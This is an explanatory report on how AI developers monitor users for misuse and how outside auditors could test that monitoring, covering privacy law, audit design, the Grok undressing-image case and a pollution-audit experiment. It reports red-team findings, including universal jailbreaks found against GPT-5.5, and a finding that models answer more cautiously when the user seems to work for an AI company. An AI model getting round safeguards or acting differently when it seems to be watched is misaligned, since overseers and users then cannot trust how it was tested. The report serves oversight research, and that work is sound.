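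Visits to those articles fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent after the revelations, depending on the comparison. They had been rising beforehand, and they declined over the following year. Comparison articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same pattern, which makes fear of surveillance a plausible cause. But Penney couldn't see individual readers or ask why they had stayed away, and public interest in terrorism may have been changing for other reasons.

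Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They asked people to rate how sensitive 282 search terms were, then tracked Google searches for those terms in 11 countries. After the revelations, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. The two studies support each other because they used different websites and different ways of choosing sensitive subjects.

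These results may understate the effect on chatbot users, who often have named accounts and may describe their own lives in detail, while Wikipedia readers usually don't log in. But they may also overstate it, because Penney studied the response to a sudden, worldwide scandal about a government that could arrest people. Most chatbot users risk at worst losing an account, and many may not know that anyone could review their conversations.

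Interviews suggest that many chatbot users may misunderstand how private their chats are. In a 2025 study, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Some wrongly believed that health privacy law protected their chats as it protects conversations with a therapist. The sample is too small to show how common this belief is, but if users think their chats are protected, monitoring may have deterred few of them so far. Publicity about court orders and police referrals could deter more.

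Self-censorship isn't always a loss, since a company would be pleased if a would-be bomber stopped asking questions. Counts of visits to an encyclopedia don't show whether the people who stayed away were would-be bombers or students writing essays. In a better test, the company would prominently tell a random half of its users that staff may review flagged chats, then compare how often the two groups ask about subjects such as depression, domestic abuse or extremism. It could count the questions without publishing any of them.

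### Summaries in place of conversations

A company can learn a good deal about misuse without letting its staff read individual chats. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in several steps:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. A program groups the summaries that have similar meanings.
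3. Another model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few different users.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and staff see only the groups that pass.

In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio recovered the mix of subjects with 94 percent accuracy. Anthropic has also used it to find networks of accounts producing spam and to spot conversations that its classifiers had wrongly flagged. Clio can therefore reduce wrongful bans as well as the exposure of users' conversations.

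Clio's privacy protections also hide some of the most dangerous users. A lone person planning an attack may not belong to any large group, so the system may discard their conversation. Clio is therefore much better at showing which kinds of misuse are common than at catching one person. Even with these protections, software reads every chat and Anthropic stores the originals. If staff want to ban the members of a suspicious group, they have to trace it back to individual accounts, and those users lose the privacy that grouping gave them.

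### Proof without a name

Cryptography could let users prove one fact, such as being over 18, without showing the AI company a passport. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks the person's documents once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When the AI company asks for proof of age, the phone produces a mathematical proof that the credential is genuine and that its owner is over 18. The company can check the proof without learning the person's name or date of birth. EU law requires member states to offer their residents a digital wallet for credentials like these by the end of 2026.

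A related idea would help AI companies detect banned users who return. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed that an issuer give each person only one credential. The person's phone would use it to create a different code for each website. An AI company would recognise someone who tried to open another account, but it couldn't match their code with the ones they used elsewhere.

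This would work well against a thief who signs up again, but less well against one who buys or borrows someone else's credential. The separate codes would also prevent AI companies from sharing a list of banned users, a measure Feldman and colleagues want for biological tools. The credential wouldn't help people without documents, because the issuer still has to check who they are. A credential that hides the user's name would also make it harder for a company to tell the police who is planning an attack, though the company might still have a payment record or network address.

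### Keeping less and checking fewer people

Quickly deleting conversations limits what a thief, an employee or a court can obtain. But it also removes the history a company needs to recognise an attack spread over many sessions, and evidence a user might need to dispute a ban.

Courts can override a deletion schedule, as Wang did with OpenAI in 2025. The publishers now want OpenAI to retrieve and share chats it has already deleted, as Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and have asked the judge to punish it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company facing a lawsuit therefore can't safely promise users that their chats will disappear after 30 days. A promise not to store the chats at all is more reliable.

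Another way to reduce the harm is to check identity only when someone wants access to a dangerous ability, as OpenAI does for its most permissive hacking models. Most people would then never have to show a passport. A list of those who did would be valuable to a thief, because it would show whose accounts to target for access to hacking tools. The approach also does little about fraud, propaganda or planning a shooting, which need only ordinary abilities such as writing well. Anthropic's published triggers for identity checks go well beyond dangerous abilities.

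### Limits in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to monitor users but requires them to justify it. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as a legitimate interest in preventing fraud that outweighs the harm to users. It must collect no more data than it needs and keep the data no longer than necessary. Preventing misuse is a strong reason to screen requests but a much weaker one to keep every innocent user's chats for years.

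The GDPR is stricter about face scans. It prohibits companies from using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Consent is hard to rely on if users who decline lose their accounts, so a company would be legally safer if it offered another way to verify, such as a video call with a member of staff.

The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where such a decision is allowed, the person can usually demand that a human reconsider it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision when another company relies heavily on it. A misuse score that leads almost automatically to a ban might therefore qualify, though courts haven't settled whether losing a chatbot account is serious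 enough.

Human review of every ban would be expensive. Spending ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in six months would take roughly 2,000 people working full-time. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would take about 70. A company could probably afford a careful human review for everyone who appeals, even if it couldn't afford one for everyone it bans.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states can't require telecom companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Later rulings allowed exceptions, including for serious threats to national security. A law ordering AI companies to keep every conversation would probably face a similar challenge, and the companies could point out that conversations reveal more than a list of phone calls does.

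### Limits in American law

The First Amendment restricts the US government but not private companies, so Anthropic can demand a passport or ban a user for an unpopular opinion without violating it. A law that forced Anthropic to demand the passport could violate the amendment, because Americans have a right to speak anonymously and to receive information.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The justices thought people would be afraid to ask. If a law required people to register under their real names before asking a chatbot about explosives or extremism, they could make much the same argument.

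The Supreme Court has been more tolerant of checks that protect children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The majority accepted that the law burdened adults but considered the burden incidental to keeping children from material they had no right to see. That reasoning could support age checks for sexual chatbots, but it offers less support for identifying everyone who uses a general-purpose assistant, since adults have a right to most of what it produces.

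Self-censorship alone may not be enough to bring a case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs had shown only that knowing about it discouraged them from speaking. They needed to show a more specific harm. A user locked out by a government-ordered identity check could probably do so, but a user who had merely stopped asking questions might not.

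## How is an AI developer audited for misuse risk?

Companies' own figures don't show how many misusers they miss or how many innocent people they ban. An outside auditor with enough access could estimate both, but no published audit appears to have done so. Outside assessors have mostly tested what models can do and rarely examined how companies monitor their users.

### The model, the safeguards and the organisation

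An audit of the model tests how much it could help someone do harm if it had no safeguards. For the break-in example, an auditor might give the model a practice network to attack and see how far it gets. The auditor needs a version without trained refusals or filters, which only the developer can supply. With the public version, the auditor may get a refusal and be unable to tell whether the model has the skill.

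To audit the safeguards, an auditor measures how much effort it takes to get past them. With the developer's help, the auditor can attack the system with each filter switched on and off to learn which one stopped which attack. Outsiders can also attack the system, and a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because a criminal may have more time or skill.

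In an audit of the organisation, auditors check whether staff follow the company's own procedures. The evidence includes release checklists, records of alerts that staff passed to their managers, notes of decisions, and interviews. At OpenAI, an auditor could ask who received the advice that two reviewers allegedly gave about the Tumbler Ridge account, and why the company didn't act on it. Someone without internal access can't establish whether staff follow the published policy.

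A good audit result in one area can mislead people about the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor may examine the main chatbot while the company supplies a partner with a version that has weaker filters. The company may also change a filter after the test. A malicious user may combine harmless-looking answers from several accounts, and anyone who steals the model's parameters can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

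### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can prove depends largely on the auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor sends requests and reads the answers, as a user does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the reasoning it produces before an answer, and white-box access adds the model's parameters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents, logs, source code and versions of the model that do not refuse requests.

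They propose four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
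| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records and interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access and authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the auditor's own monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

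The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026 the paper described level 1 as achievable immediately and level 2 by mid-2026. It recommended level 1 for all developers near the frontier and, fairly soon, level 2 for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

For misuse, the biggest gain comes from moving from level 1 to level 2. A level 1 auditor can learn whether the model writes working attack code and whether its filters fail in obvious ways. But the auditor needs the records and interviews of level 2 to find out whether anyone reads the alerts and what happens next.

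The proposal excludes developers who release their models' parameters and companies that merely deploy someone else's model, though both groups matter for misuse. The small software firm in the break-in example would therefore not be audited, even though it may know the customer best. Brundage and colleagues chose to focus on developers because a fix by the developer improves every product built on the model, and they accept that risky uses need separate checks.

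Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. The lead author runs AVERI, which promotes auditing. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that plans pilot audits but doesn't aim to become a regular auditor.

### From the standard to the report

Misuse audits don't yet have a good standard to test developers against. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Auditors can use the law, industry practice or the company's own framework, but company frameworks are often vague. If a developer promises only to "monitor for misuse", it could pass by employing one reviewer. An auditor could test a more precise promise, such as suspending 95 percent of accounts within an hour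 of an attempted break-in.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues question whether four popular proposals, including auditing, are technically and institutionally feasible. They also warn that making a rule concrete exposes conflicts between the values behind it. For example, a company could meet the one-hour promise by suspending anyone who mentions a network, so the standard also needs a limit on wrongful suspensions, and someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

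Next, the auditor and the company agree on the scope, which the auditor needs to be free to widen if something unexpected turns up. The report should list whatever they left out and why, including anything the company refused to show. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, but the warning is sound.

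The contract then sets out the auditors' access. They can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, which protects trade secrets and dangerous information. They also need to talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none.

Before testing, the auditor should write down the questions, the measures and what will count as a failure, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards. The auditor should also confirm that the tested version is the one customers use, and the company should agree not to train its models on the test questions. Even then, a model may behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an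 AI company. The effects were small on average, but they could make safeguards look better than they are, which is a reason to run some tests from ordinary accounts.

Once the auditor has drafted its findings, the company can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. The auditor records the company's objections, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes. The company can also fix faults before publication, in which case the auditor should repeat the tests that failed. The company has its best opportunity to press for softer wording at this stage.

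After the audit, the company's board and sometimes a regulator receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Some redaction is reasonable, because a precise description of how to evade a filter would help people misuse the system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company would reserve the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from outside evaluators' reports, but not merely unfavourable findings. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, expects commercial and political interests to influence redactions anyway. An auditor could reduce that risk by stating publicly how much the company removed and whether the removals were justified.

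### Audits since the proposal

Assessors have gained deeper access since January 2026, but mainly to study AI systems acting on their own. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI examining how it monitors AI agents. Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder, says the two groups found a large gap in coverage and that OpenAI redacted much of their 61-page report.

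In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Neither project tests how well OpenAI catches people misusing ChatGPT.

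The access may also be narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but said that they didn't have the same access as employees. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The public could learn of the dispute partly because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo discuss the conditions and limits of its work.

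More audits should follow, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Desai points out that the underlying accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. A company could therefore keep its promise with anything from a brief check of its paperwork to a thorough investigation of its user monitoring.

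### Testing user monitoring with 300 accounts

An auditor can test user monitoring by posing as a misuser. Suppose the auditor and a few senior people at the company agree on suspicious patterns, such as asking how to get into dozens of unrelated networks. Investigators then open 300 accounts and act out those patterns. The staff who review alerts don't know which accounts are tests or when the test will happen.

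If the company catches all 300 test accounts, its true miss rate may still be above zero. A company that misses 1 percent of such accounts would catch all 300 about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99 to the 300th power is roughly 0.05. At any higher miss rate, a perfect score would be less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the company misses no more than about 1 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three estimates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of tests, and it works well for all but the smallest samples.

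| Test accounts, all caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to the patterns the investigators acted out, in the proportions they used. If they tried ten patterns with 30 accounts each, the limit for any single pattern would be about 10 percent. Real misusers will look for methods that are not on the investigators' list, and the test would provide no evidence about those.

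The accounts also have to be independent. If the investigators paid for all 300 with ten bank cards, a company that links accounts by payment method might find all of them by spotting one on each card. The result would then be closer to that of ten tests, with a limit of 26 percent.

Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would undermine this kind of test, so the auditor needs ordinary accounts. But opening accounts to simulate misuse usually breaks the company's terms of use, so they want a "safe harbour", a promise that the company won't sue or ban auditors who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. The rules for this test should limit attacks to machines the auditor owns. At least one person at the company should know about the test, so that staff don't report the auditor to the police. Because the auditor can't legally forge 300 passports, testing identity checks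 would require volunteers with real documents.

The auditor should record how long each account stayed open and how much usable help it got, because a count of caught accounts wouldn't show delays. In one of the attacks described earlier, Claude was inside the victim's network within four hours, so a ban the next morning would have come too late. If the company banned all 300 accounts but 60 had already received working attack code, it prevented the harm in only 80 percent of the tests.

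The auditor also needs to measure wrongful bans. Investigators could open another 300 accounts and behave like innocent people whose work looks suspicious, such as security testers or crime novelists. This would show how the company treats borderline users, but it would probably miss a low error rate across all users. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people, which meant about 100,000 false flags in the earlier example, has a 74 percent chance of flagging none of 300 typical accounts.

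Re-examining a random sample of actual bans gives a better estimate of how many were wrongful than appeal figures do. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If an auditor re-examined a random 1,000 of those bans and judged 50 to be wrong, that would suggest between about 420,000 and 720,000 wrongful bans in total. The appeal figures allow a much wider range, from 42,000 to 1.2 million. The auditor could also have new reviewers decide a sample of appeals without seeing the original decisions. If the new decisions often differed from the originals, the share of successful appeals would be weak evidence of how many bans were justified.

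### Reading logs without exposing users

Test accounts show how a company responds to staged behavior, so an auditor also needs records of real users. The company could label each account with a random code and give the auditor only the codes. The auditor would choose which accounts to examine, because a company that picked the sample could leave out its mistakes. Software would then remove names, addresses and other identifying details from the conversations in those accounts.

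The auditor would read the remaining text on a company machine that can't copy or send it, and take away only totals. Brundage and colleagues note that companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets. They suggest that, for more sensitive material, an AI system could summarise the records so that the auditor doesn't see the originals. Anthropic's own staff already use a similar system, Clio. These methods limit how many people see a conversation and what they can do with it, but a reader may still recognise someone from an unusual life story, even without a name.

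A purely random sample would be a poor way to find missed misusers. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 100 people planning serious harm among nearly 100 million unflagged users. An auditor would have to examine about 3 million of those accounts to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of them. Human reviewers also wrongly cleared 90 such people, but they cleared only about 99,000 accounts in total, so a sample of about 3,300 would give the same chance. An auditor should therefore concentrate on accounts that reviewers cleared and those that scored just below the threshold for a flag, and take a smaller random sample of the rest.

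The auditor can also use the test accounts to check the logs. The auditor knows exactly what the investigators typed, so if any of their conversations are missing, the company's records are incomplete. Where the company has agreed to keep no logs, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for some business customers, the auditor would have to rely on test accounts or ask the customer for its own records.

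### Paying and finding auditors

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from consulting for it. They want auditors to avoid consulting for the companies they audit, disclose financial ties, and observe a waiting period when moving between an auditing organization and an AI company. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the companies they audit.

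Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few leading developers. An auditor with five equally large clients and no other work would get 20 percent of its fees from each. A fixed fee wouldn't remove this dependence, since the auditor may also need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

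Insurers, business customers or a regulator could pay for audits instead of the developer, perhaps from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence about how well they work. Some evidence comes from Esther Duflo and colleagues' experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. When auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks, they reported pollution more truthfully and the factories polluted less. AI audits are harder to check than audits of chimney emissions, but random assignment and central payment could also remove AI auditors' incentive to please the client.

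Close access can also weaken auditors' independence. Chiodo warned that auditors who work beside a company's staff and join them for drinks may find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the auditors would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

There are also few auditors to rotate. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. At that time METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate AI companies and check their claims. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. A misuse audit could draw on a wider range of people, such as fraud investigators and content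 moderators, who know how to judge an account even if they have never trained a model.

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to accredit auditors, using standards approved by the government. The body could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials. They compare it to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. One of its hardest jobs would be keeping the standards current without letting companies learn to pass the test while neglecting everything else.

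### When the system changes after the audit

If a developer changes a filter a week after an audit, the report no longer describes the current system. Brundage and colleagues propose that every conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and lapse when those conditions change significantly. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as company procedures, once or twice a year, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor daily changes. There is no agreement yet on how big a change should trigger a new audit.

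An auditor could spread out the test accounts in the same way. Opening 25 every month would still give 300 tests a year and a better chance of noticing a sudden failure. But a perfect score in one month would only show that the miss rate was below about 11 percent. A company worried about a particular change could pay for a larger test that month.

### Government or private auditors?

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine fields to work out which parts of auditing governments should do themselves. The cases, mostly American, were civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, risk monitoring of financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each, they asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

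Public bodies were more involved where third parties could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, government had a large role in all three tasks. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies supervised the auditors.

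Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could audit company procedures and security and run black-box tests. A public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

The comparison shows who audits in each industry, but it doesn't measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that an auditing arrangement will work if the type of auditor suits the risks. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of danger from that of market concentration.

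Brundage and colleagues prefer that private auditors do most of the auditing, with governments setting the rules and supervising. They doubt that governments can match AI companies' salaries or keep up with the technology. That is a serious difficulty, but a government with enough money can hire experts. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in January, at least twice as many as METR. A private auditor also has to recruit from the same small pool and may depend on the developer for income.

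The best auditor for misuse risk may depend on the kind of evidence. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require secret information that a government already holds, and the possible harm is very large. But many people would be more alarmed by a government official reading users' conversations than by a private auditor doing so. A government institute could therefore test the most dangerous abilities, while a private auditor samples the logs and runs the test accounts under a public body's supervision.

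## Do audits and legal duties change what developers do?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to being a government auditor of AI safeguards. Developers have responded to weaknesses it found, but nobody appears to have measured whether their fixes reduced misuse. The best evidence that audits can reduce harm is still the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

### Outside tests of AI safeguards

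AISI studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, Computer Weekly reported. They look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. Finding one took minutes on earlier models and several hours on later ones, though safeguards still varied widely in quality.

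In spring 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping hackers. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. The test clearly changed what OpenAI did, but without a repeat test of the finished system, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that the repair was good enough.

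Six hours is a serious obstacle for a casual fraudster but a small one for a state-sponsored hacking group. Automation may also reduce the human effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

AISI has had similar results in biology, where its tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Both companies work with the institute voluntarily, so the findings may not hold for developers that refuse to let testers in.

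When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests them again, according to the company's *GPT-5.6*. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, the later model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Path to Astra*.

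The share of requests that got through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, which is a large improvement. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from outside testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits new training techniques, and cites both internal and external testing as evidence that they worked.

A safeguard that fails 8.5 percent of the time can still leave a persistent attacker with good odds. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closed the account after three attempts, the chance would fall to 23 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure, but the example shows why monitoring accounts is useful even when a safeguard is well tested. OpenAI already treats accounts it considers higher-risk more cautiously.

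All these figures measure how hard a model is to misuse under test conditions. Measuring an effect on actual misuse would require comparing how often people got harmful help before and after a repair, or from tested and untested developers. The cases of Zhipu and the bird flu researcher suggest that safeguards frustrate some users, but not that outside tests were the reason.

### The Grok images of January 2026

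Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social platform, X. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes how, in late 2025, people began using it to turn photos of real women and children into realistic pictures of them undressed. Users only had to supply a photo and a few words. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that some of the images showed children in sexualised positions or being physically hurt.

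Vergnolle, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Another group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images, and that 81 percent of those images showed people who presented as women. Some such pictures are legal and consensual, so the 53 percent doesn't measure abuse, but it does suggest that sexualised pictures were a common use of the tool that week.

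X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*). Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images of people.

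The regulators have moved much more slowly than X did. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open in mid-October, with no finding against the company. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Vergnolle reported that the European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December.

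British law also covered only part of the problem. The relevant duties apply to services where users share content with each other, so Ofcom is investigating X as a platform. In February Ofcom publicly explained the law's limitations for AI chatbots. In September it warned platforms that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Ofcom's investigation has produced one definite change, on a different subject. Its staff found that accounts that hadn't completed an age check could, in some circumstances, still see pornography that X had restricted to adults. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

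### Punishing users or changing the product

Punishing users should have been relatively easy in the Grok case. Many of the requests were public posts, so AI Forensics could study them from outside, and X could see who had asked for what without searching private conversations. Companies rarely have such good evidence against hackers or fraudsters.

Even so, punishing users had serious disadvantages. It could begin only after Grok had made the picture, and by then other people might have copied it. X would have had to judge a huge number of requests, and the police would have had to trace the users. A restriction on the product applies to every user at once and protects the person in the photo before the picture exists. It also takes little away from innocent users, since few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photo.

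Nobody seems to have measured how well either response worked. The AI Forensics data end on 1 January, so they can't show whether X's warning discouraged anyone. The claim that the restrictions worked comes from X, and users may have moved to other tools. Still, X restricted the product within about two weeks of the warning, which suggests it didn't expect the warning to be enough.

The law's contribution is harder to judge. X acted ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, but public outrage was growing at the same time. British law had required X to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content since March 2025, and that duty didn't prevent the images. The threat of an investigation may have worked better than the duty because it made inaction riskier for X.

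An outside audit might have found the weakness earlier. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of 2025, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. An auditor who asked for the staff list and a record of safety tests would have had reason for concern before anyone posted a picture.

The case is strong evidence for changing the product when the output is itself harmful and the developer can recognise it. It is much weaker evidence for doing so in the break-in example, where the company still needs to know something about the user.

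### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to measure its pollution in three different seasons. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. Doing the measurements properly at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

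The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories and randomly chose about half for new rules. Each of those factories had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more.

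Under the old rules, the audits were badly misleading. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. Auditors reported nearly three-quarters of their readings as just below the limit, where a false number was unlikely to attract attention.

The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within a pollution limit. Across all pollutants, such reports fell from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives, rather than a lack of skill, had caused the false reports.

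The factories' emissions also fell by 28 percent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre to which Duflo and her co-authors belong. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories that stayed under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated effect shrank by a third to a half, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

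The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to gain from cleaning up, while a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on doing so. The authorities did punish factories, cutting off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial.

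The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some, though weaker, evidence that the bonus helped. Random assignment alone might not have worked if the fee had stayed too low to pay for real measurements.

More frequent inspections were less efficient. In a related study, regulators had to inspect and threaten many more factories to get a few to clean up, according to a project summary on Grantome. In 2012, Gujarat's pollution board approved new audit rules based on the trial, and it put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had supported the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't pick a lenient one for a factory.

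### Companies that decide whether the rules apply

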